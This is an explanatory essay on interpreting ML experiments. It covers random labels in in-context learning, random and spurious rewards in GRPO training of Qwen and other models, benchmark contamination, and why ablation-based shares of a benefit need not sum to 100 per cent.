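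### Random labels in a prompt

Large language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This is called *in-context learning*. For example, to classify financial news, a user might give the model sixteen sentences, each labelled "positive", "neutral" or "negative", followed by a new sentence to label. The obvious explanation for why this works is that the examples teach the model which texts go with which labels.

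Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the demonstrations' labels with random ones from the same set. They tested six models on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, scoring answers in two ways. A *direct* model scores each label by its probability given the text, and a *channel* model scores it by the probability of the text given the label. Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 points, with averages of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Demonstrations with random labels still generally did much better than no demonstrations.

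Random labels remove the correct pairing but keep a good deal else. The researchers identified three kept properties: the kind of text, the set of possible labels and the format of texts paired with labels. They then destroyed these in turn:

| Examples in the prompt | Keeps | Destroys | Introduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels, each equally likely | Kind of text, set of labels, format | Correct pairing, label frequencies | Wrong examples |
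| Random labels at their true frequencies | The same, and label frequencies | Correct pairing | Wrong examples |
| Random English words as labels | Kind of text, format | Set of labels, correct pairing | Labels that are never valid answers |
| Unrelated sentences with random labels | Set of labels, format | Kind of text, correct pairing | Text about other subjects |
| Texts without labels | Kind of text | Set of labels, format, correct pairing | A list with no answers |

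Unrelated sentences lowered scores by a further 3 to 16 points in most cases. Random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points for direct models but by at most 2 for channel models, presumably because a channel model never has to produce a label. Scores with unlabeled texts were about as low as with no examples, or lower.

The second row of the table shows that "random labels" can differ from the true labels in frequency as well as in pairing. If most of the news is neutral, drawing the three labels equally often misrepresents how common each one is. When Min and colleagues drew them at their true frequencies, the loss fell from 1.9 to 1.3 points for one model and from 5.0 to 3.5 for another. Wrong frequencies therefore caused nearly a third of the loss that had seemed to come from wrong pairings.

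Another variant may have failed because of something it introduced. The researchers repeated the test question in every example, each time with a random label. This made the text of the examples identical to the test question, yet the variant did worse than most of the others. The researchers suspect that the model treated the repeated text as a separator between examples.

### When correct labels matter

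Min and colleagues concluded that correct labels are not required, and their scores support this for most of the tasks they tested. They also wrote that the small loss "strongly suggests" that models do not rely on the pairing, which is a stronger claim. A model might use the labels when they fit a pattern and fall back on what it learned in pre-training when they don't. Random labels would then lower its scores only slightly, even if it had been using the correct ones.

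There were also exceptions to the averages. On a dataset of financial news, random labels lowered one model's score by nearly 14 points. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) re-examined the experiments and found that models were insensitive to labels in some settings but not others. It also found that reversing the labels lowered classification scores substantially.

Unlike random labels, reversed labels still follow a rule, because every "positive" becomes "negative" and vice versa. A model that learns from the examples should therefore give reversed answers and be marked wrong. Researchers have to mark its answers by the reversed labels to find out whether it has learned the rule. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) did this for one group of tasks and found that all the models it tested could learn the reversed labels, including some with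 little more than a billion weights. Completely wrong examples also lowered the models' scores considerably under ordinary marking.

Other recent studies found reversal harder. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models could not reverse their labels on tasks such as sentiment. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that examples in the prompt worked badly when yes-or-no answers were reversed, while fine-tuning on examples worked much better. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model tested on financial news adopted altered labels, but needed many more examples to do so than to adopt a persona. So models can learn a pairing from a prompt, but whether they do depends on the model, the task, the number of examples and how strongly pre-training favours the usual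 meaning of the labels.

Correct labels don't guarantee a benefit either. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) cites a review that says "I can't say this film is wonderful", correctly labelled "negative". Such an example can still mislead a model about the next review. An example's wording matters as well as its label, and an experiment that changes only labels cannot measure the effect of wording.

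### What the recovered part supports

A successful substitute supports only the inference that the properties it keeps are together sufficient for the recovered part of the benefit in that setting. In the experiments by Min and colleagues, the kind of text, the set of labels and the format were together enough for most of the benefit. This doesn't show that each of them is necessary, and channel models did almost as well without the right set of labels. It also doesn't show that correct labels contribute nothing when they are present.

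The setting includes what the model has already learned. A model trained on many film reviews needs little help to connect praise with "positive". Min and colleagues expected random labels to fail on tasks whose pairings of text and label did not appear in pre-training, where the text, labels and format would not be enough.

The inference also assumes that the gain did not come from anything the substitute added. This is a reasonable assumption for wrong labels in a prompt, which are unlikely to help. It is much less safe when the substitute changes how a model trains, as random rewards do in reinforcement learning.

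## When a substitute works by a route of its own: random rewards

When a substitute recovers most of a benefit, it is tempting to conclude that the original works in the same way. Written out, the inference is:

1. The original ingredient raises the score by some amount.
2. The substitute raises it by nearly as much.
3. So the original gets most of its gain by the same route as the substitute.

Steps 1 and 2 do not establish step 3, because different mechanisms can produce the same score. In a much-discussed 2025 experiment, the substitute was a reward assigned at random.

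### How the training works

The experiment used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program marks the model's answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, write that this approach underpins most open reasoning models. The usual algorithm is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of responses to the same problem, often 16.
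2. The program gives each response a reward of 1 or 0.
3. Each response gets an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes every token of a response more likely if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose only one of the four responses in a group is correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct response therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all four responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

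The model often makes several updates from one batch of responses, so its probabilities drift away from those it had when it wrote them. *Clipping* limits this drift. For each token, training tries to increase the smaller of two quantities:

ratio × advantage, and clipped ratio × advantage

The ratio is the token's new probability divided by its old one. The clipped ratio is that ratio held within fixed limits, typically 0.8 and 1.2. Raising the ratio above 1.2 brings no further gain when the advantage is positive, and neither does lowering it below 0.8 when the advantage is negative, so the push on the token's probability stops at those limits.

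### What each reward recovered

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from Alibaba with 7 billion weights and extra training in mathematics. Before this training, it solved 49.4 per cent of MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems. The researchers then changed the rule for giving rewards and kept the other training details the same. After 300 steps, the results were:

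| Reward | Which responses earn a 1 | Gain in points | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Those that match the answer key | 29.1 | 100% |
| Majority vote | Those that match the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 | 93% |
| Wrong label | Those that match a common wrong answer | 24.1 | 83% |
| Random | Any response, with a probability of one half | 21.4 | 74% |
| Format | Those with something in an answer box | 13.8 | 47% |

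The majority-vote result is the least surprising, because a model's most common answer is often right. Shao and colleagues suggest two explanations for the wrong-label result. Many wrong answers are close to the right one, so the reasoning that leads to them may be mostly sound. A response also has to state a readable answer before it can match any label, so this reward works partly as a format reward.

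The gains from the random, wrong-label and format rewards add up to 59.3 points, or 204 per cent of the benefit, so the percentages cannot be parts of a whole. Each comes from a separate training run that started from the same 49.4 per cent, and the sum can count the same points more than once.

The figures have also changed between versions. An earlier abstract, which Chandak, Goel and Prabhu quote in an online critique, listed 16.4 points for format, 24.6 for wrong labels, 26.5 for majority vote and 28.8 for correct answers. On those figures, the format reward recovered 57 per cent of the benefit instead of 47. Shao and colleagues' revised abstract of February 2026 keeps the 21.4 points for random rewards and 29.1 for correct ones, but no longer lists the other three figures.

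The fraction recovered depends even more on when training stops. After 150 steps, the format reward had recovered 76 per cent of the benefit and random rewards 54 per cent. By 300 steps, random rewards had recovered more than the format reward.

### Similar gains from different answers

If random and correct rewards worked by the same route, they should change the model's answers in similar ways. Shao and colleagues looked at one habit, writing Python code in answers. Before the training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65 per cent of its answers to MATH-500. It could not run the code, so it made up the output, but 60.9 per cent of its answers with code were right, compared with 28.0 per cent of those in words alone.

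After 150 steps of training, the model used code in 93 per cent of its answers with the format reward and 82 per cent with random rewards. With correct rewards, the use of code first rose and then fell, to 47 per cent. Shao and colleagues also sorted the 500 problems by whether the model used code before and after training. From their percentages it is possible to work out how many more problems in each group the trained model got right:

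| How the model answered, before → after | Correct | Wrong label | Random | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code → code | 14 | 28 | −9 | 21 |
| Words → code | 36 | 71 | 64 | 83 |
| Code → words | 32 | 4 | 7 | −2 |
| Words → words | 62 | 18 | 16 | 8 |
| All 500 problems | 144 | 121 | 78 | 110 |

With correct rewards, about two-thirds of the improvement came from problems that the trained model answered in words, while with random rewards, most of it came from problems where the model switched from words to code. The recovered fraction does not show this difference.

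The model might have switched to code on problems where it would have improved anyway, so the table does not prove that switching caused the gains. But Shao and colleagues also tested the habit directly by forcing the untrained model to begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent. They then changed the rewards so that a response containing the word "python" could never earn a 1. The format reward no longer helped, but correct rewards still did. Wrong labels still gave the full gain on MATH-500 and a smaller gain on harder tests, so code cannot be the only useful habit that uninformative rewards bring out.

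They did not report the same test with random rewards, so the evidence about code in that case is correlational. It does not explain how random rewards could favour any habit.

### Does clipping favour old habits?

Random rewards should have no effect on average, because a response's advantage is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever the response contains. Many correct responses are rewarded by chance, but this doesn't help, because just as many are penalized.

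Shao and colleagues proposed that the push comes from clipping. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Mingqi Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token that had a probability of 0.5 when the model wrote the response, which makes its limits 0.4 and 0.6. If chance updates carry it above 0.6, rewards no longer push it up but penalties still push it down. If they carry it below 0.4, penalties no longer push it down but rewards still push it up. The limits therefore hold the token near its starting point. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the token never reaches the upper limit, and the only push that doesn't average out is upwards. Clipping thus makes likely tokens more likely, along with any habit the model already has.

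To test this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, two of which made only one update per batch, so the probabilities had no time to drift. Random rewards produced the gain of about 21 points and more code with clipping, but no reliable improvement over 650 steps without it. Runs without clipping were erratic, though, and some seeds reached high scores.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with nearly the same settings and got a different result. Their runs without clipping often improved, and some with clipping got worse. Clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens. They calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that clipping provides no meaningful signal.

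That calculation is weaker evidence than the runs because it compares sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards, the ordinary signal points up as often as down, so its total effect over *n* updates grows roughly with the square root of *n*. The total effect of a push that always points the same way grows in proportion to *n*. Even if each push is 17 times smaller than the ordinary signal, its total effect catches up after about 300 updates. A rare and small bias could therefore matter in a long training run.

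The runs without clipping are harder to dismiss, because if the model can improve with clipping turned off, clipping isn't necessary for the gain. Clipping might still make the gain more likely, and a few erratic runs can't rule that out. Chen and colleagues also found that the model's outputs became more uniform with clipping and more varied without it, yet scores could rise in both cases. This counts against the idea that random rewards help only by making the model do more of what it already does most often.

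### Had the model seen the test?

Mingqi Wu and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation. Qwen's pre-training text may have included the benchmark problems and their solutions, a kind of leak known as *contamination*. Training with random rewards would then help the model retrieve answers it has memorized.

Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases and answered 53.6 per cent of the problems correctly without being shown the full text. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems published after Qwen's release, Qwen completed none. This is strong evidence that Qwen had memorized much of MATH-500, though it doesn't by itself show that random rewards work through that memorization.

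To get problems that the model could not have memorized, Mingqi Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions of any length from random numbers and operations. They then trained the model on expressions with five or ten steps. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, beyond the model's best of 16 attempts before this training. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step expressions, and these faded on ten-step ones. Rewarding only wrong answers made performance collapse.

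The researchers argued that if random rewards worked because of Qwen's mathematical ability, those rewards should also have worked on the new problems. But besides being new, the problems also require different skills, since they are long sums with awkward decimals and MATH-500 consists of competition problems. The model was probably less sure of its answers from the start, too. Exact answers were so hard to get that the researchers had to give partial credit for near misses in the runs with correct rewards. The arithmetic test is therefore also a substitute, and it removes familiarity with this kind of problem as well as memorized answers.

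Haoze Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, separated contamination from existing ability by looking for tasks that showed no sign of contamination but that the models could often solve within several attempts. One was Operation, a set of puzzles that use newly defined mathematical symbols. Neither Llama nor Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose relative of the mathematics model, could complete any of the puzzles from their opening words. Yet random rewards raised Qwen's score on them from 27.2 to 53.6 per cent and Llama's from 60.4 to 69.2. On most of the tasks where the models were weak, random rewards helped little or not at all. So contamination isn't necessary for a gain from random rewards, although it may still account for much of the gain on MATH-500.

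Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorized answers inside the trained model. After training with wrong-label rewards, Qwen found the MATH-500 answers more predictable, but the text as a whole, including the problems, less predictable. For Llama and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, both became less predictable. When the researchers copied the output of certain middle layers from the trained Qwen into the untrained one, the untrained model produced many of the answers that Qwen had learned to get right. The same procedure did almost nothing in Llama.

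These results fit the contamination account well, but Yan and colleagues classed a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That assumes part of what they wanted to show, since training could also correct an answer by improving the model's reasoning or formatting.

They also report a small gain on LiveMathBench, where memory cannot help. The same questions improved under correct, wrong and random rewards, and this overlap is better evidence of a shared route than equal average scores would be. It isn't conclusive, because questions a model only just gets wrong are likely to improve under almost any training.

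### How low was the baseline?

The gain may also look large because the untrained model could have done much better than 49.4 per cent. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results for the same models, and found that most of the papers reported considerably lower scores. In quite a few cases, even the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when properly evaluated. Chandak and colleagues suspect that much of the training fixed problems with prompts, answer formats and settings that could be fixed without reinforcement learning. Lyu's results with different answer extractors show how large such effects can be.

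Mingqi Wu and colleagues identified a likely cause in Qwen's official *chat template*, the standard text placed around a user's question. The template substantially lowered the score of the base model, which had never trained on conversations. Without the template, the base model already scored about as well on MATH-500 as it did after training with it.

In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues also reported that a prompt unrelated to mathematics raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. If the resulting score of 68.8 per cent were the baseline, the benefit of correct rewards would shrink from 29.1 to 9.7 points, and random rewards would recover 2.0 of those, or 21 per cent instead of 74. The comparison is a little unfair, since the researchers searched for a prompt that suited the untrained model, and the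 trained ones might have gained from a better prompt too. But it shows that most of the points that random rewards recovered were available without any training.

A low baseline explains why there was so much room for improvement, but not how training on random rewards produced that improvement, since rewards assigned by coin toss go to badly formatted answers as often as to well-formatted ones.

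Some researchers doubt that random rewards help reliably. Chen and colleagues describe experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it. Oertell and colleagues attribute the reported gains to quirks of the algorithm and the evaluation. But they used different training problems from Shao and colleagues, cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, and used a fifth of the learning rate. Weaker training may therefore explain why they found no consistent gain.

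### Do strong models simply lose less?

Chen and colleagues' own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to a model that already answers most problems correctly. They define damage as the advantage that correct responses should have received but didn't. If *c* of the *G* responses in a group are correct, the expected damage is

*c* × (*G* − *c*) / *G*

With 16 responses, this is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. The damage also varies less from group to group when 14 are correct, which may be why accurate models train more smoothly.

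But the formula doesn't explain an improvement. With perfect marking, the correct responses in a group would receive a total of *c* × (*G* − *c*) / *G* before the division by the standard deviation. The expected damage equals this total for strong and weak models alike. It is smaller for a strong model only because the total is smaller. On average, then, random rewards give correct responses no push.

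Their experiments are more informative than the formula. Random rewards improved a version of Llama trained on a stronger reasoning model's outputs, and QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model from the Qwen team. They did not produce similar gains in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller sibling of the original model. Chen and colleagues concluded that contamination cannot account for the effect. The small Qwen model's result suggests that contamination isn't enough, although Shao and colleagues found that the model did improve after a slow start. The improved Llama is weaker evidence against contamination, because Chen and colleagues say that both the model it came from and the model it learned from show contamination on MATH-500.

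### The same model at different ages

Qwen and Llama differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference matters. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using *checkpoints*, copies of one model saved at different points in its training, which share the same architecture and number of weights. They took checkpoints of OLMo-2, which has 7 billion weights, and trained each with correct or random rewards on newly generated arithmetic word problems.

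An early checkpoint, after 34 billion tokens, barely improved with either correct or random rewards. By the end of pre-training, at 3,896 billion tokens, the model started at 2.5 per cent accuracy and gained an average of 79.5 points from correct rewards, but only 4.3 from random ones. The developers then trained it on more carefully selected, task-focused text. After 5 billion tokens of this text, the model started at 13.5 per cent and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards.

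The eight runs behind that average varied widely. Four reached between 59 and 77.5 per cent, and the others did far worse. Across twelve later checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three gained more than 10 points. Mao and colleagues often plot the best run for each checkpoint, which makes the change look cleaner than it is. Some runs with random rewards will do well by luck, so the averages are a better guide.

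They tested Chen and colleagues' account most directly by training two neighbouring checkpoints, one from the end of pre-training and one from 5 billion tokens later, on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. When the responses came from the older checkpoint, the older checkpoint gained an average of 0.6 points and the newer one 4.5. When they came from the newer checkpoint, the average gains were 2.9 and 13.7. The number of wrongly rewarded responses was the same for both checkpoints, so it cannot explain why the newer one gained more, and something about the weights themselves must matter.

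Mao and colleagues also replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. With random rewards, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 per cent to 68.5 per cent in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy never exceeded 23 per cent. The model therefore improved without practising on any meaningful problems, presumably by becoming more likely to use a style of answering it could already produce. Mao and colleagues accept that the change may be that shallow.

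Memorized answers are also unlikely to explain these gains, because the problems were generated. But the task-focused text may well have contained similar problems, so familiarity could still contribute.

In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi concluded that the mechanism was still an open question. They list clipping, contamination and model strength as competing explanations, and note that the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Each explanation could be partly right. Clipping or luck might lead training to amplify a useful habit or a memorized answer that the model already has, and a poor prompt leaves room for the score to rise.

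### What other models and tests revealed

Random and correct rewards are not interchangeable, whatever the answer to that question. The table below compares them on several models and tests. The middle five rows are results from Haoze Wu and colleagues, and the OLMo-2 scores are averages over runs from the end of pre-training.

| Model | Test | Before | Random rewards | Correct rewards | Recovered fraction |
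|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.4 | 70.8 | 78.5 | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 40.8 | 57.5 | 71.0 | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Operation puzzles | 27.2 | 53.6 | 82.4 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BBH (multi-step reasoning) | 45.2 | 32.7 | 62.7 | −71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 38.6 | −93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Operation puzzles | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 | 56% |
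| OLMo-2-7B | Generated arithmetic | 2.5 | 6.8 | 82.0 | 5% |

Correct rewards improved the score in every row, including those where random rewards lowered it. If correct rewards worked only by bringing out existing habits, as random rewards do, they should have failed in the same rows. They must also work by at least one other route, and the obvious candidate is the information they provide about which answers are right.

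Random rewards helped Llama on one test and hurt it on another, so "works on Qwen, fails on Llama" is too simple a summary. Haoze Wu and colleagues suggest that the model's existing ability at the task matters more than its family. Their results mostly fit this, but random rewards also raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 1.5 to 10.2 per cent on a set of logic puzzles it had been very poor at.

Shao and colleagues saw a similar change between two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition. On the 2024 problems, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 problems, which appeared after the model's training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The comparison is rough because each year has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the score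 by 3.3 points.

None of this shows how correct rewards produced their 29.1-point gain on MATH-500. A second route that is essential for Llama might contribute little in Qwen, where the easier route is available. The best evidence about Qwen is that it used code less under correct rewards, and that it still improved when responses with code could not earn a reward. So, unlike the format reward, the correct rewards did not depend on code, though both may have raised scores in other ways, such as through clearer answers or better recall.

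The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new training methods on several model families and using spurious rewards as a control. Gupta and Joshi, who found that 44 of the 46 training studies in their survey used a Qwen model, also recommend random and format rewards as baselines. These controls help test a claim that a new reward teaches a model to reason. If a random reward raises the score as much, the score doesn't support the claim. The claim could still be true, because the new reward might teach the model something that a different test would reveal.

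## Why the shares credited to different parts need not add up

The shares of the benefit of correct rewards that random, wrong-label and format rewards recovered add up to 204 per cent. Such shares need not add up to 100 per cent unless each part brings the same gain whatever else is present. Otherwise a part's share depends on how researchers measure it, and one careful team can credit a part with most of a benefit while another credits it with very little.

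### Four scores for two parts

Suppose a training method has two ingredients, A and B, which together raise a benchmark score from 50 to 70. Two more scores, for A alone and for B alone, complete a two-by-two table. In this invented case, either ingredient can do most of the work by itself, which makes it a case of *redundancy*:

| Redundancy | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 50 | 65 |
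| With A | 65 | 70 |

Adding A to the baseline raises the score from 50 to 65, which recovers 15 of the 20 points, or 75 per cent of the benefit. Removing A from the full method lowers the score from 70 to 65, which loses 5 points, or 25 per cent. The figures for B are the same.

In a case of *synergy*, neither ingredient does much without the other:

| Synergy | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
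| Without A | 50 | 53 |
| With A | 52 | 70 |

Adding A now recovers only 2 of the 20 points, or 10 per cent, but removing it costs 17 points, or 85 per cent.

Any such table can be written with four letters:

| General form | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | *s* | *s* + *b* |
| With A | *s* + *a* | *s* + *a* + *b* + *c* |

Here *s* is the baseline score, *a* and *b* are the main effects of adding each ingredient alone, and *c* is the interaction. The interaction equals the score with both ingredients, minus the two scores with only one ingredient each, plus the baseline. In the redundancy table *c* is −10, and in the synergy table it is +15.

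Adding A to the baseline gains *a* points, while removing A from the full method loses *a* + *c*. The gains from adding each ingredient sum to the benefit minus *c*, and the losses from removing each sum to the benefit plus *c*. The shares therefore total 150 per cent by adding and 50 per cent by removing under redundancy, and 25 per cent by adding and 175 per cent by removing under synergy.

Both measurements are correct, but they are useful for different decisions. Someone starting from nothing who can include only one ingredient needs to know how much adding it would help, while someone who wants to make a working system cheaper needs to know how much worse the system would get without a given ingredient.

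The recovered fraction measures the effect of adding a part. If a substitute keeps A and destroys B, it scores *s* + *a*, and the remaining gap, *b* + *c*, is how much the score drops when B is removed. In the redundancy table, a researcher who builds a substitute from A will find that it recovers 75 per cent and may credit the other 25 to B. A researcher who starts with B will get the same numbers but may credit 75 per cent to B and 25 to A.

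The gains did not add up in Tang and colleagues' distillation experiments on CIFAR-100. Targets with class similarity raised accuracy by 1.79 points over ordinary labels, targets with the teacher's confidence raised it by 2.57, and a mixture of the two raised it by 2.73. Adding class similarity to the confidence targets gained only 0.16 points. The overlap makes sense because both targets soften the labels, though mixing them may also have weakened each one.

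Whether two parts interact can also depend on the scale of the score. Suppose each part multiplies the odds of a right answer by nine, whether or not the other is present. Starting from 50 per cent, one part raises accuracy to 90 per cent and both raise it to 98.8 per cent. The parts do not interact in log-odds. In percentage points, adding one part alone recovers 82 per cent of the benefit, while removing it from the pair loses only 18 per cent. This difference arises because there is little room for improvement near 100 per cent, but it can look like strong redundancy. If a part helps in one setting and does harm in another, however, the interaction remains under any rescaling that keeps the scores in order.

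With more parts, there are many more possible interactions. Three parts have three pairs and one triple, and the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have 10,296 pairs alone. A single average for each part can therefore hide how its effect depends on the others. *Investigating Component Contributions in Multi-Agent ML Systems* (2026) reports about 4,000 ablations across 100 data-science competitions, using an AI agent for machine-learning engineering whose components could be switched on and off independently. Running the code and revising it repeatedly helped by far the most, while memory and planning made almost no difference. Coordination between several agents could hurt as often as it helped. An average effect near zero might mean that a component does nothing, or that it helps in some combinations and harms in others.

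### Bricks and mortar

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006; first published 1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that when causes interact, there is no fact about how much of the result each one produced. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can compare their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't tell who did more by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin thought it even less sensible to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment.

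In the algebra above, *c* is hard to assign because those points are gained or lost only when both ingredients are present, and the four scores don't show which ingredient they belong to. In the extreme case, either ingredient alone leaves the score at 50 and both together raise it to 70. The whole benefit then comes from the interaction, and removing either ingredient eliminates all of it.

Scientists often try to avoid the problem by using *analysis of variance*, which divides up the differences between individuals instead of the result itself. Lewontin objected that this changes the question, and that the answer then depends on which combinations are common. With the scores in the redundancy table, A makes a difference of about 5 points among systems that nearly all have B, but about 15 among systems that nearly all lack it. A looks three times as important in the second group, even though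 the ingredients work the same way in both.

Holding one factor constant can even increase the variation. If the four combinations in the synergy table are equally common, the variance of the scores is about 64. It rises to about 72 if every system has B, because A makes a much bigger difference when B is present.

Lewontin recommended studying the *norm of reaction*, a table or graph of the outcome for each combination of genotype and environment. In his example from nature, which compared the survival of fruit-fly larvae at three temperatures, the best genotype at one temperature was often not the best at another. A two-by-two table of scores is a small norm of reaction, and printing all four scores gives readers more information than any pair of percentages.

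If *c* is zero, adding and removing a part give the same answer, and the shares add up to 100 per cent. The image network that Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues trained on brackets comes close to this. Shuffling its attention weights lowered accuracy by 1.41 points, shuffling its MLP weights lowered it by 1.27, and shuffling all the weights lowered it by 2.47, slightly less than the sum of 2.68. But Lewontin warned that a small interaction in the conditions tested does not show that the causes are additive in general, since a wider range of conditions might reveal a much larger one.

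Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, complains that Lewontin's examples do not clearly separate effects from measurable factors, which makes it harder to see how researchers could get from a difference between two plant varieties to the genes or soil conditions behind it. This is a fair warning for ablation studies too, since a large effect for "part A" doesn't show which property of A produced it, but it does not refute the argument about dividing up an interaction.

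Ablations can still support causal claims, such as "removing A from the full system lowers the score by 17 points." But those 17 points are not necessarily A's share of the 20-point gain.

### Splitting the difference

*Shapley values*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953, offer a way to divide the benefit anyway. A part's Shapley value is the average amount it raises the score when the parts are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. With two parts there are two orders. In the redundancy table, A adds 15 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 10, and so is B's. In the synergy table, A adds 2 points if it comes first and 17 if it comes second, an average of 9.5, while B adds 3 or 18, an average of 10.5.

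In the general form, the two values are *a* + *c*/2 and *b* + *c*/2. They always add up to the benefit, and they don't depend on which part the researchers happened to test first. This settles the bookkeeping, but it does so by splitting the interaction equally, which is a convention and not something anyone has observed. Very different systems can end up with the same values:

| Neither, A alone, B alone, both | Gain from adding A | Cost of removing A | Shapley value of A |
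|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 65, 65, 70 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| 50, 60, 60, 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 50, 50, 50, 70 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

A developer deciding whether to drop A would want to know which row applies, and the Shapley value can't tell them.

The values also depend on how researchers divide a system into parts. In the last row, A and B are both essential and get 10 points each. If A consists of two essential steps and researchers list them separately, each of the three parts gets 6.7 points. B's value falls by a third, although the system is the same.

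### Direct and indirect effects

The same algebra appears in *mediation analysis*, which studies how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the *mediator*. For example, exercise may lower blood pressure partly by reducing weight. The effect through weight is called indirect, and any effect by other routes is called direct.

Wu and colleagues' experiment with random weights fits this scheme. Synthetic pre-training changes both the scale of the weights and their arrangement. Giving an untrained network the trained scale measures the effect of scale without the trained arrangement, which is *a*. The reverse experiment would keep the trained arrangement but return each block to its default scale, and the benefit lost would be *a* + *c*. The two results will differ if scale and arrangement interact.

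In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) write the total effect as the sum of a pure direct effect, a pure indirect effect and an interaction, which is the benefit *a* + *b* + *c* under other names. They also point out that some writers include the interaction in the "natural indirect effect" and others leave it out. Two papers can therefore report different quantities as the indirect effect of the same component.

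### Adding and removing attention heads

Vaidvanathan and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 small. Each attention head adds information from earlier words to a running signal that all later layers take as input, so one head's effect can easily depend on the others.

Their main test was a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The score is the *margin*, the model's raw output for the right name minus that for the wrong one. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced this ability to a circuit of 26 heads. Early heads detect that one name occurs twice, later ones direct attention away from it, and *name movers* copy the remaining name to the output.

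Besides zero and mean ablation, researchers often use *resample ablation*, which replaces a head's output with its output on another prompt drawn at random. Vaidvanathan and colleagues chose the other prompt deliberately, using the same sentence with three different names, none repeated. They could then put a head's original output into a run on the altered prompt, or remove it from a run on the original prompt by substituting the head's output on the altered one.

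Adding one name mover's original output raised the margin by 2.58, but removing it from the original run lowered the margin by only 0.29, the same pattern as in the redundancy table. Of all 144 heads, this name mover ranked first by the effect of adding and 12th by the effect of removal. An early head that helps to detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern, ranking 19th by adding and second by removal. Adding its output raised the margin by only 0.02, presumably because the heads that would have used the information were still processing a prompt with no repeated name. Eight other early heads with related roles were in the top 26 by removal but not by adding.

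Across all 144 heads, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.51 on this task, and in the larger GPT-2 medium the correlation was only 0.15. It was 0.996 on a task about verb agreement, where the two prompts differed in a single word. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a limit that helps to explain this:

size of interaction ≤ change in the head's output × change in everything else × greatest curvature

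"Curvature" measures how nonlinearly the rest of the network responds. When two prompts are almost the same, both changes are small, so the interaction must be small too. A small interaction therefore doesn't show that the network is additive, just as a short piece of a curve can look straight. Lewontin's warning about narrow ranges applies here too.

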